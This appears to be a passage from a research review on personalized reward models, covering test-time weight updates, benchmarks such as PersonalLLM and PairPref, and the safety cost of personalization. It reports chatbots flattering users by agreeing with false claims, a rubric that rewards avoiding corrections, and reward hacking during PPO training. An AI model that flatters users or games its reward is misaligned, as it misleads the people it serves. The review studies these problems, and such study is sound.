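P-TTT gives each user a temporary copy of a matrix W and updates it from that user's choices. Each block of a language model contains a step that multiplies a vector k by such a matrix. At the end of a response, k summarizes the prompt and the response. In a simplified model with one block, the part of the score that depends on W is v·(Wk), where v is the vector the scoring layer uses to turn the result into a number.

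Let k⁺ be the vector for a chosen response and k⁻ the vector for the rejected one. The update should raise the score of the chosen response relative to the other, so it should reduce this loss:

loss = v·(Wk⁻) − v·(Wk⁺)

The gradient of v·(Wk) with respect to W is the matrix v·kᵀ, in which each entry is one entry of v times one entry of k. A step of size η against the gradient of the loss is therefore:

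new W = W + η·v·(k⁺)ᵀ − η·v·(k⁻)ᵀ

The update adds the chosen response and subtracts the rejected one. After all the user's past choices, the score of a new response with vector k has changed by:

Δr = η · |v|² · Σ_i ( k_i⁺·k − k_i⁻·k )

The product k_i⁺·k is large when the new response resembles the one that the user chose in case i. New responses thus gain points for resembling chosen responses and lose points for resembling rejected ones. (The full method uses a learned transformation of v in the update, but the principle is the same.)

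Swapping every label exchanges k_i⁺ and k_i⁻ and turns Δr into −Δr, so the personal part of the score must respond to the labels, at least in this simplified model. Whether the final ranking changes also depends on the gap between the shared model's scores. Suppose the shared model puts a detailed soup recipe 0.5 points ahead of a short one, and a user's history moves the gap by one point towards the short recipe. The short recipe then leads by 0.5 points, and with the labels swapped the detailed one leads by 1.5. If the detailed recipe had started two points ahead, it would win with either history.

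The rest of the model learns through ordinary training with these updates in place, so that similar vectors come to indicate similar appeal to a user. This training matters because the update rule alone doesn't determine what counts as similar. For example, two recipes could be similar in their ingredients or in how much they explain.

P-TTT's average flip rate was 77.81%, compared with 14.05% for in-context learning. The next table gives test accuracy in percent with the Qwen model.

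| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry training | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| In-context learning | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| PLUS | 51.8 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| GPO | 50.5 | 55.4 | 50.3 |
| VPL | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| SPL | 52.7 | 58.8 | 50.2 |
| MRM | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| In-Place TTT | 50.3 | 52.7 | 50.1 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

With the Llama model, P-TTT scored 74.5%, 64.6% and 62.5%, and MRM was again second, at 70.7%, 62.3% and 57.4%.

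MRM and P-TTT were the only methods clearly above chance on UF-P-2, and both use the labels to set the direction in which a user's weights change. The other methods rely on a network to learn what the labels mean. In-Place TTT also updates weights for each user, but its training objective is to predict text rather than preferences, and it did no better than chance. Using that objective in P-TTT lowered its accuracy on UF-P-2 from 75.4% to 50.1%.

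P-TTT was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as in-context learning, because the model doesn't have to process the history again when it scores a response. Keeping the history in the input as well changed accuracy by less than half a point.

A longer history of choices probably wouldn't fix many of the remaining errors on UF-P-2. The dataset leaves out pairs on which its two users agree, so in principle a single past choice is enough to identify the user. The model then only has to judge which response GPT-4 rated as more helpful or more honest, depending on the user, and small language models may be poor at this.

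The evidence is still narrow. Neither language model has more than about a billion parameters, every user is simulated, and each history has four choices. The UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 tests use new prompts but the same two or four types of user as the training data. PersonalLLM includes 20 new users, who account for half the test examples, but the paper doesn't report accuracy on them separately.

### How realistic are PersonalLLM's users?

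Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, collected 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight responses each from strong language models of the time. They wanted responses that differ in appeal more than in quality. To simulate users, they took ten existing reward models and gave each user a random set of weights:

R_u(x, y) = w_u1·RM_1(x, y) + … + w_u10·RM_10(x, y)

A setting controls how different the users are. If it is very low, most users follow a single reward model, and if it is high, they all tend towards the same average. At the settings the researchers examined, the most popular response won a majority of users for only about half the prompts. When a reward model judged responses on behalf of written personas instead, the most popular response won a majority for nearly 90% of prompts. Zollo and colleagues present the dataset as a testing ground for methods and don't claim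 that their users closely resemble people.

The simulated users in PersonalLLM make choices using the same formula as methods that give each user a few weights, which should make those methods look better than they would with real people. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRe, one of these methods, beat ordinary training by five points for new users on PersonalLLM but did slightly worse than ordinary training on PRISM, which has real users.

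### Learning from responses that nobody compared

Users provide few choices, but a language model can write as many responses as a developer wants. PerSPL, from October 2026, is designed to learn from such responses by estimating which ones each user would like. For example, it could label a brief recipe as good for an experienced cook and bad for a beginner, even though neither has seen it.

Ordinary reward scores don't allow such guesses because only the gaps between them have a meaning. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, but the rejected response with 100 points looks far better than the chosen one with 1. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty during training:

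penalty = average of ( (r(chosen) + r(rejected)) / 2 )²

This pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. Both pairs in the example would move to 0.5 and −0.5, and a score above zero would then mean about the same thing for both prompts.

Next, the method uses each user's labelled choices to estimate the probability that a response with a given score is chosen. It applies this estimate to the unlabelled responses and keeps only the confident guesses, for example those above 80% or below 20%. It then trains a new model on the real choices and these guesses, and repeats the process.

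The table shows percentage accuracy for new users on four datasets. HelpSteer2 contains human ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Xu and colleagues simulated users by combining these ratings using random weights.

| Dataset | Users | Choices from each new user | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 9 | 89.0 | 94.0 (LoRe) | 95.5 |
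| HelpSteer2 | Simulated | 10 | 63.2 | 70.9 (MRM) | 71.2 |
| Reddit summaries | Real | 50 | 64.3 | 69.8 (MRM) | 70.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real | 12 | 78.1 | 78.4 (LoRe) | 81.0 |

Ordinary training scored 89% on PersonalLLM, which suggests that these simulated users mostly agreed with one another, unlike those in the P-TTT experiments, where ordinary training scored at chance.

The largest gain with real people was on Chatbot Arena, but the test involved only 38 users, half of them new. The confidence intervals reflect differences between repeated training runs, so they don't show how much the result would change with other users.

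The unlabelled responses themselves added little for new users. On HelpSteer2 and the Reddit summaries, they raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points when the scores were centred. Without centring, they lowered accuracy for known users by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

Even when Xu and colleagues reversed half of the labels at random, PerSPL was 6.7 points more accurate than MRM. Labels like these contain no information about what anyone prefers, so the advantage must come from something else, possibly the Skywork model that supplies the representations or the way PerSPL restricts its weights. Some of PerSPL's advantage with real labels could have the same source, rather than come from learning individual users' preferences better.

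### Specialized experts that a few examples can recombine

Weights for each user work best if the shared reward functions differ from one another. A mixture-of-experts reward model has several small scoring layers, the experts, and a router that decides how much each one counts for a given prompt:

r(x, y) = π_1(x)·r_1(x, y) + … + π_K(x)·r_K(x, y)

Wang, Mu and colleagues found in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (June 2026) that ordinary training leaves these experts nearly interchangeable. The router gave them almost equal weight for every prompt, so changing the weights could have little effect. The researchers added three terms to the loss. One rewards the router for relying on few experts per prompt, another rewards it for using all the experts across prompts, and the third penalizes experts whose judgments are correlated.

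They trained this "sparse" model on ordinary preference pairs, then adapted only the router, using 50 examples of a single criterion from RPR, such as humour. Across seven criteria, average accuracy rose by 25.81 points to 72.1%. The same model without the three terms gained 9.57 points, reaching 53.5%. With five examples, the gain was about 14 points.

Part of the improvement may come from reversing the model's usual choices. On linguistic creativity, the sparse model was right 30.8% of the time before adaptation, so always making the opposite choice would have scored 69.2%. The adapted model scored 74.0%. On humour, it scored 80.6%, more than the 70.2% that reversal alone would have achieved.

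A person's preferences are also much more complex than a single criterion. On PersonalLLM's simulated users, the sparse model gained only 2.5 points from adaptation, while the version without the three terms lost 0.7. The specialization modestly reduced general accuracy, by about one point on a large mixed dataset and nearly three on a collection of Reddit answers.

The experts were also easier to understand. One dealt mainly with competitive mathematics and another with requests for advice, so a developer could see which experts were given more weight for a user. However, Wang and colleagues warn that readable preferences could expose sensitive information.

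### Learning from what users wrote

All of these methods need users to compare responses. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses the user's own writing as the standard instead. It generates many candidate responses to a prompt the user once answered, and measures how much each one's wording overlaps with the user's answer. A small network with 1 to 30 million parameters learns to predict this overlap from the language model's internal representations of the prompt, the user's history and the candidate.

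Without using any labelled choices, the network performed as well as methods such as PAL, VPL and SynthesizeMe on explanations of recommendations. The method suits tasks where the response should sound like the user, but it would be misleading for the beginner asking about lentil soup, who wants a recipe they couldn't have written.

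## Do better scores on these tests mean better responses for users?

A high score on these tests benefits users only if the labels reflect what people want and the reward model is also good at judging the new responses a chatbot writes for them. Researchers have tested these conditions much less often than they have measured accuracy.

### What the scores measure

The table compares the main tests. The last one, Pref-LaMP, comes from *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025). In it, a reward model has to choose between the title a researcher gave a paper and the title of a similar paper by someone else. The last column gives the pairwise accuracy, in percent, of models that don't know the preference.

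| Test | Preference | Users | Writer of the responses | Accuracy without the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMGAP | Stated in the request | None | Language models | 50 |
| RPR | Stated as a criterion or scenario | None | GPT-4 Turbo | 49 to 52 |
| RABench | Stated as a principle | None | Language models | 67 |
| UF-P-2 | Inferred from past choices | Simulated | Language models | 50 to 62 |
| PersonalLLM | Inferred from past choices | Simulated | Language models | 49 to 89 |
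| Personalized RewardBench | Inferred from a profile | Real | A language model | About 70 |
| PersonalRewardBench | Inferred from past choices | Real | Language models | 63 to 67 |
| Pref-LaMP | Inferred from past titles | Real | Researchers | 85 |

None of the tests in the table combines real users with a baseline near 50%. RMGAP and RPR have the clearest baseline, about 50%, but language models wrote nearly all of their preferences. On the tests with real users, a model can score well without any information about the user. In Pref-LaMP, for example, the rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a model can often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract.

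RMGAP also covers only some of the ways in which users differ. All its requests are in English, and the responses in a set differ in style but not in substance. A nurse asking about a drug may want dosages, while a patient may want to know whether it's safe to drive, and RMGAP can't show whether a reward model would give a higher score to the response each of them needs. Zhou and Li acknowledge that they left out cultural context and the user's background. They also leave open whether the ranking of reward models would change if people had written the requests and responses.

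### Are synthetic preferences realistic?

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the people they were supposed to represent. It invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk with four versions of a chatbot, without telling them which was which. GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographics and what they had written about their values and how an AI should behave.

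On average, the simulated users ranked the four versions much as the real ones did, but predictions for individuals were far worse. When GPT-4o was given a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People weren't fully consistent either, and ranked their highest-rated version first in only 68.8% of cases. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, its accuracy fell to 32.3%. It also ranked the version listed first as the best in 44.9% of trials and the one listed last in only 7.2%.

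A synthetic test could therefore rank reward models roughly correctly but have the wrong labels for many users. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might simulate people better. The labels in RMGAP were also easier to produce, because the language model only had to write a request that suited a given response, not predict a particular person's choice.

The general priorities people state can also be a poor guide to what they choose. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the original PRISM data from 1,396 people. Participants had said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, before rating responses out of 100. The researchers matched each quality with a measurable feature of the text. A stronger stated priority raised the weight on the matching feature by only 0.09 points on average, with a standard error of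 0.08.

Part of the problem was that most of the measured features corresponded poorly to what people perceived. Participants who cared about a quality still did give higher ratings to language models that other people had found strong on it. Specific requests were also informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. This partly supports testing reward models with specific requests, as RMGAP does, rather than with general statements of taste.

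Chen and colleagues also help explain why reward models gain so little from personal information about real users. Participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, with an average weight of 0.23 and a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights are normally distributed, as the researchers' model assumes, about 9% of people would favour the shorter of two otherwise similar responses.

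But the researchers couldn't reliably identify these people from a median of six conversations each. Feature weights estimated from half of a person's conversations correlated only 0.02 on average with those from the other half. Simulations showed that real differences of the estimated size would produce similarly low correlations. Personal information raised accuracy on new choices from 65.8% by at most 0.13 points, whereas a better model of everyone's pooled choices raised it by 1.11 points. A small gain on PRISM is therefore weak evidence that people want the same things.

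### Six reward models put to use

Zhou and Li didn't test whether a higher RMGAP score leads to better responses. *Personalized RewardBench* ran such a test with six scalar reward models. In one experiment, each reward model chose the best of 16 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. In another, each reward model supplied the scores for training that language model with PPO. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, graded the resulting responses from 0 to 1 against the user's rubric. Without any reward model, the average grade was 0.136.

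| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Grade, best of 16 | Grade after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 68.5 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1B) | 66.9 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (3B) | 66.8 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 0.219 | 0.329 |

InternLM2-7B came first on every measure, but InternLM2-1.8B, which had by far the lowest accuracy, came second in both downstream tests. Spearman's rank correlation between accuracy and downstream results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, where 1 means identical orders and unrelated orders average 0. With six models, random orders would produce correlations at least this high about 33% and 25% of the time, respectively. The correlation would have to reach 0.83 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

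The paper nevertheless calls benchmark accuracy "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a language model. It cites measures that emphasize the top of the ranking, such as normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). The benchmark's ranking of the models had an NDCG of 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for PersonalRewardBench's ranking of the same models.

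These figures are less impressive than they look. The paper's version of NDCG gives the model that did best downstream a value of 63 and the others 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, then discounts each value by the model's place in the benchmark ranking. With the best model in first place, NDCG can't fall below 0.90, and a random order of the other five would average 0.94. The benchmark's NDCG is high because it placed InternLM2-7B first, and its order for the other five was worse than a typical random one. Finding the best model is useful, but a random ranking would also put it first one time in six.

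The paper also argues that the rankings are robust because each model's accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs per domain. More pairs make each accuracy estimate more precise, but the correlation depends on only six models, four of which are within three points of one another.

The researchers also left out PPO's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes reward hacking more likely. Training with two of the reward models lowered the average grade below 0.136. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the grade was 0.361 on lifestyle questions but 0.022 on questions about society. Differences this large suggest that unstable training or reward hacking affected the ranking as much as reward model quality did.

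It is also unclear how independent the downstream grades are of the benchmark. According to the paper's main text, Gemini-3-Flash generated the benchmark's responses, but according to an appendix, Qwen2.5-32B did. If Qwen generated them, the way it satisfies rubrics influenced both the benchmark and downstream rankings, which could make them agree more.

Most importantly, the reward models in this comparison weren't given the user's profile when their benchmark accuracy was measured, so the correlations can't show whether a reward model that adapts better to its users would lead to better responses for them.

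### Guiding a response word by word

Rezk and colleagues studied a different use of reward models. They argue that training a language model for each user costs too much and that best-of-N sampling is too slow. Their alternative is reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model influences each token as the language model writes. The language model proposes several likely tokens, and each token v gets a score:

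score(v) = ln π(v | x, y) + w · r_u(x, y + v)

Here π is the language model, x the prompt, y the response so far, r_u the reward for user u, and w the weight on the reward. The method adds the token with the highest score to the response, then repeats.

Scoring a response while it is being written requires different abilities from ranking finished responses. For one thing, the reward model has to score fragments, although its training and tests mostly used complete responses. It may correctly give a low score to a finished recipe that is too brief for a beginner, but score the recipe's first three words unreliably.

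The size of the reward gaps matters too. Suppose the language model gives "Simmer" a probability of 0.6 and "First" a probability of 0.2, and "First" would lead to the detailed recipe that a beginner wants. The log-probability of "Simmer" is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the reward for "First" is higher by 0.5 and w is 1, "Simmer" still has the higher combined score. If every reward were three times as large, "First" would score higher by about 0.4. Tripling the rewards doesn't change any ranking, so both versions of the reward model have the same accuracy.

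Errors can also build up, because each token affects everything that follows. Rezk and colleagues note that a single badly scored token can change a response's length or topic.

They first checked whether more accurate reward models make this combined score more accurate. They applied the score to pairs of finished responses and counted how often it favoured the preferred one. For summaries of Reddit posts, where they could compare eight methods, Kendall's correlation between the accuracy of the reward model and that of the combined score ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the language model. On PRISM, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.29. These correlations are weak, but eight methods are too few to rule out a moderately strong relationship.

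Rezk and colleagues then had the language models write titles for the abstracts in Pref-LaMP. They compared each title with the researcher's own using ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words that ranges from 0 to 100. These are some of the results for the largest language model, which has 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Reward model accuracy (%) | Shared words (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | none | 45.5 |
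| Ordinary reward model | 85.0 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5 | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6 | 37.6 |
| Examples of the user's titles in the prompt | none | 48.9 |

The ordinary reward model was 19 points more accurate than LoRe, but the titles generated with each were equally close to the originals. LoRe's accuracy also varied by several points between training runs, while its ROUGE-1 score barely changed. This may be because the rewards rarely affected which token came next. If so, the experiment is better evidence about this way of using rewards than about the value of an accurate reward model. VPL's low score is also uncertain, because it varied greatly between runs.

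The results show the danger of using the same reward model to guide outputs and evaluate them. The ordinary reward model scored titles generated with its guidance above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, but its guidance had raised ROUGE-1 by only half a point.

Putting relevant examples of the user's earlier titles in the prompt worked best for the two larger language models. It beat the best reward-guided method by 1.7 points with the 3-billion-parameter model and by 2.9 points with the 7-billion-parameter model. Reward guidance did better with the two smaller models.

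Word overlap is a rough measure of what a user wants, since researchers might be just as happy with a title they didn't think of. These findings also don't directly apply to best-of-N sampling, where the reward model ranks finished responses, as it does in the tests.

### Can reward models predict human ratings?

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used real people's conversations with a chatbot. Annotators identified which facts about a user were relevant to a new prompt. Five language models then wrote a generic response and a personalized one that drew on those facts. Three annotators compared the two on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral and higher ratings favoured the personalized response.

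The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized responses as no better than the generic ones and gave an average rating of 3.18. The same language models, acting as judges, gave average ratings between 3.41 and 4.02. Several open models gave higher ratings to responses that mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but such mentions made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings.

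Zhang and colleagues also trained small reward models to predict the human ratings, but the predictions had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the actual ratings. The best chatbot judge, Llama-3.3-70B, reached 0.38, even though it overrated personalized responses the most.

The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, with a correlation of 0.325. Their disagreement limits how well any model can do, but the limit is well above 0.3. A standard formula for averaging noisy ratings implies that a perfect predictor of the annotators' shared judgment would have a correlation of about 0.77 with their average rating. A single annotator would have a correlation of about 0.40 with the average of the other two. The reward models were therefore not far behind a single person, but they missed much of the annotators' shared judgment. The study collected only 1,101 ratings, so the models also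 had little data to learn from.

The annotators judged responses on the user's behalf, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, ideally, the user would judge them. A low correlation with these ratings doesn't necessarily mean a reward model would do badly by the user's own standards.

### When users judge for themselves

A few studies have collected users' own judgments. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* reports that 34 participants in a 2026 study preferred a personalized assistant's response to a non-personalized one in 62% of comparisons. But the participants also liked assistants that asked before acting, which probably appeals to most people, so some of the advantage may come from generally better behaviour rather than from personalization.

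Kirk and colleagues could separate the two effects because one of their four chatbots had learned from everyone's preferences and another had also learned from each participant's own. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how often participants chose each version's first response as the best, and how they rated the full conversations relative to the original model on a 100-point scale.

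| Version | Best first response (%) | Rating relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's preferences and adapted to the individual | 31.8 | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's preferences | 28.5 | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0 | 0 |
| Given information about the user in the prompt | 17.7 | −3.6 |

Training on everyone's preferences produced about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Adapting to the individual added about 1.5 points, a small but statistically significant gain. When participants ranked the versions after talking with them, the difference between the two trained versions wasn't significant.

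Length explains part of these results. Each additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The version with user information in its prompt wrote the shortest responses, which accounts for much of its poor performance. The individually adapted version still did better than the original after the researchers adjusted for length.

This is the most direct evidence that training a model on people's past choices can produce responses those same people prefer, even two years later. But Kirk and colleagues used a personalized form of DPO, which has no separate reward model, so their experiment can't show whether a reward model's benchmark score would have predicted the improvement.

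## Which preferences should change the ranking, and which should not?

People may prefer a response because it meets their needs or because it flatters them, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward both qualities. Testing whether the model generalizes across users' preferences doesn't separate the two, because the test uses each user's preference as the correct ranking.

When a nurse and a patient ask about a drug, their preferences should usually affect the ranking of responses. But if the drug is dangerous with alcohol, a response that calls the combination safe shouldn't rank higher just because the patient would rather hear that. At most, the patient's preference should favour a gentler wording of the same warning. Preferences also shouldn't override other people's interests. For example, a cook's love of celery shouldn't favour a soup recipe that contains it if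 the soup is for a guest who is allergic.

### What the tests leave out

Benchmark designers have mostly avoided cases like these. Zhou and Li kept only correct answers to RMGAP's mathematics and coding tasks, and only harmless prompts in its Safety domain. *Personalized RewardBench* is designed to pair responses that are equally good in general and differ only in how well they meet the user's needs.

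These choices make it easier to defend labels that differ between users, but they also leave the tests unable to detect a model that adapts too much. A reward model that would rank a false answer first for any user who wanted it could still get a perfect score on RMGAP's mathematics tasks, because they contain no false answers. The original RewardBench contains wrong and unsafe responses, but it doesn't include users who want them.

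### Does personalization make reward models less safe?

Training on users' preferences might also damage a reward model's judgment on questions where tastes are irrelevant. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call this damage the "personalization tax". They compared eight approaches on three datasets:

- P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style.
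- Their version of PersonalLLM has eight simulated users, each represented by an existing reward model.
- The Reddit summaries come with choices by five real annotators.

To measure the tax, they took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, trained it further on each dataset, and tested it on the original RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in percent for the two simulated datasets.

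| Reward model | PersonalLLM: users' choices | Safety | Reasoning | P-SOUPS: users' choices | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 62 | 92 | 84 | 51 | 92 | 84 |
| One model for everyone | 73 | 83 | 75 | 49 | 70 | 58 |
| One model, with the user's ID in the prompt | 72 | 83 | 75 | 50 | 70 | 54 |
| A separate model for each user | 77 | 88 | 83 | 66 | 82 | 77 |

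Further training on users' choices seems to cause the damage that Dong and colleagues attribute to personalization, which they conclude can reduce performance on safety and reasoning by up to 20%. With P-SOUPS, the model trained on everyone's choices lost 22 points on safety, even though it didn't personalize. Training a separate model for each user reduced the loss to 10 points and predicted users' choices much better.

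Contradictory labels may explain part of the difference. The P-SOUPS users disagreed about nearly every pair, so their pooled labels were close to noise. On the Reddit summaries, where the annotators mostly agreed, the separate models kept their accuracy on safety (93%) and reasoning (84%).

A loss of 10 points is still serious, because it raises the error rate on safety from 8% to 18%. Developers could test whether this loss is avoidable by mixing ordinary safety pairs into each user's training data.

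### When a preference doesn't apply

Even a harmless preference shouldn't guide every answer. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether chatbots can tell when to set one aside. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the user's preference, the request and four candidate replies the same, and changes only the situation.

In one pair, the user thinks food is worth ordering only if it is mouth-numbingly hot, and asks what to order at a noodle restaurant. Nobody is sharing the user's bowl in the first situation, but in the second the user is sharing with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The candidates are an extremely hot dish, a medium one, a mild noodle soup and an irrelevant remark about pizza delivery. The extremely hot dish is right in the first situation, and either of the milder dishes is right in the second.

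About 40% of the pairs change who is present or whom the recommendation is for. The rest change other details, such as the user's budget, available time or physical state.

The main measure, selectivity, is the difference between two rates:

selectivity = share of cases using the preference when it applies − share using it when it doesn't

A model that always follows the preference has a selectivity of zero, as does one that never follows it. Lu and colleagues also counted how often a model got both situations right, which random choices would achieve 12.5% of the time. These are the results for four of the eight models, in percent:

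| Model | Chose the preferred reply when it applied | Chose it when it didn't | Both choices right | Both written answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 | 11.5 | 66.4 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 14.7 | 57.9 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9 | 22.9 | 57.9 | 18.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1 | 57.4 | 23.6 | 3.6 |

When Claude Opus 5 chose among the replies, it more often failed to follow a preference that applied than followed one that didn't. In free writing, the usual error was following a preference that didn't apply. Across the eight models, 71% to 92% of the scored pairs had answers that used the preference both when it applied and when it didn't.

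For example, one user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the reply with the urn coffee from the list, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop.

The two kinds of result aren't directly comparable, because another language model graded the written answers and Lu and colleagues excluded answers that hedged between two options. Choosing among fixed replies is closer to what a reward model does, but Lu and colleagues didn't test any reward models.

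The scores also overstate how much the models' choices depended on the preference, because the situation alone often hinted at the right reply. When Lu and colleagues removed the user's stored preferences, five models still had a selectivity of 28 to 37 points, more than half of the 54 to 58 points they had reached with those preferences.

In addition to sensitivity as Zhou and Li define it, PairPref requires the ranking to change with the situation s while the preference z stays the same, so the score becomes r(x, z, s, y). A model could respond perfectly to every change in z and still have a selectivity of zero.

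Checking that a preference is relevant to the request isn't enough to decide whether to use it. A classifier that saw only the preference and the request recommended using the preference in both situations for 99.4% of pairs. An instruction to consider whether a preference applies reduced Claude Opus 5's misuse of preferences from 11.5% to 3.6%, but it made seven of the eight models less likely to use preferences that did apply.

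In Sen's terms, the taste for very hot food is non-basic, since the user would probably drop it for a shared meal. If so, setting it aside serves both the user and the companion. Cases where the user would insist on the preference are harder.

### The case for adapting to each user

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, argue that supposedly universal standards already reflect particular people's preferences. Developers have typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 paid annotators, who followed guidelines written by a few researchers. Adapting to individuals would give a say to other users, including those the defaults serve badly because of their culture or way of speaking. Halpern and colleagues also object that a single reward discounts minority views, as the Borda count example showed.

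Dong and colleagues' results show how large the effect can be. User 8, one of their PersonalLLM users, agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent. The "personalized reward model" learns a vector for each known user along with preferences that users share.

| Method | Average over eight users | User 8 | Worst-served user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 72 | 35 | 35 |
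| GPO | 72 | 81 | 46 |
| Personalized reward model | 84 | 57 | 57 |
| A separate model for each user | 81 | 71 | 71 |

GPO and the single model have the same average accuracy, but GPO is more than twice as accurate for user 8. The method with the best average accuracy is less accurate for user 8 than a separate model is.

But User 8 is a reward model, so its unusual tastes may not resemble any person's. The five real annotators of Reddit summaries each agreed with the majority's choice 81% to 87% of the time. None of them was in a minority comparable to User 8's, though five people are too few to show how common such users are.

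If the goal is to adapt to each user, the labels should come from that user's own choices, and a benchmark should report accuracy for the worst-served users as well as the average.

### The case for a shared standard

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that an assistant should meet the standards appropriate to its role, which society would have to work out. They point out that annotators who judge whether a response is helpful or truthful are already applying a standard, not simply reporting what they would enjoy. A good assistant would still learn what each user wants, but the user's wishes wouldn't define good assistance. For example, if an angry user wanted to hurt someone, the assistant might try to dissuade the user.

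If most annotators don't notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their pooled judgments will probably miss them too, so the majority's preferences shouldn't always decide the ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most, and in some cases going by the strongest objection.

Flattery is one reason not to treat a user's approval as the standard. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots agree with claims they should correct or qualify. They used 3,298 messages written for simulated users, and sometimes put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points, with increases from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile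 made little difference.

A written criterion can reward flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values likely to encourage it, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write a rubric for each. The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on scores from a judge that used the rubrics. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with these rubrics and 36.9% with rubrics for the opposite values. The effect is modest, and its direction varied when the values were chosen at random. But a reward model that followed the social harmony rubric perfectly would do well on a test of stated preferences.

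Evidence on whether people prefer flattery is mixed. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How much flattery a reward model learns may therefore depend on who chose between the responses and what the researchers asked them to judge.

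*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers haven't clearly separated flattery from personalization. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, argue that a model can personalize without flattering. In a political discussion, it could recognize the user's views and still introduce other views.

Kirk and colleagues warn that personalization may also entrench users' views, because a user's choices shape the responses they see, and those responses shape their later choices. This argument rests largely on analogies with social media and recommender systems. Cai and colleagues, who developed one of the methods for learning from past choices, acknowledge that a reward model trained only on one user's feedback may amplify extreme preferences.

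A loss of privacy is more certain, because a model can't adapt to people without information about them, and the most useful information may be the most sensitive. It also becomes harder to hold anyone accountable, because if a user's own choices trained the reward model that favoured a dangerous answer, the developer and the user could each blame the other.

When one response is better by a shared standard, changing the user's profile should not change the ranking. These pairs should be tested against a fixed answer key like RewardBench's, but with user profiles added. The flip rate, which is how often the ranking changes with the profile, should ideally be zero on these pairs and high on pairs where the ranking should depend on the user's tastes.

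### Adapting within common bounds

Kirk and colleagues propose a compromise with three levels. The law forbids some content for everyone, such as incitement to genocide. Companies then set their own limits, and one might allow far-left or far-right positions that another rejects. Users decide the rest, including style and reading level, but can't override the legal or company limits. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the proposal, makes the provider of the underlying model responsible for enforcing the legal limits. It would let users have a rude or sarcastic chatbot, but not a racist or extremist one.

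The framework deals better with harm than with facts. A false statement about a drug may be legal, in which case the framework leaves it to the company's discretion.

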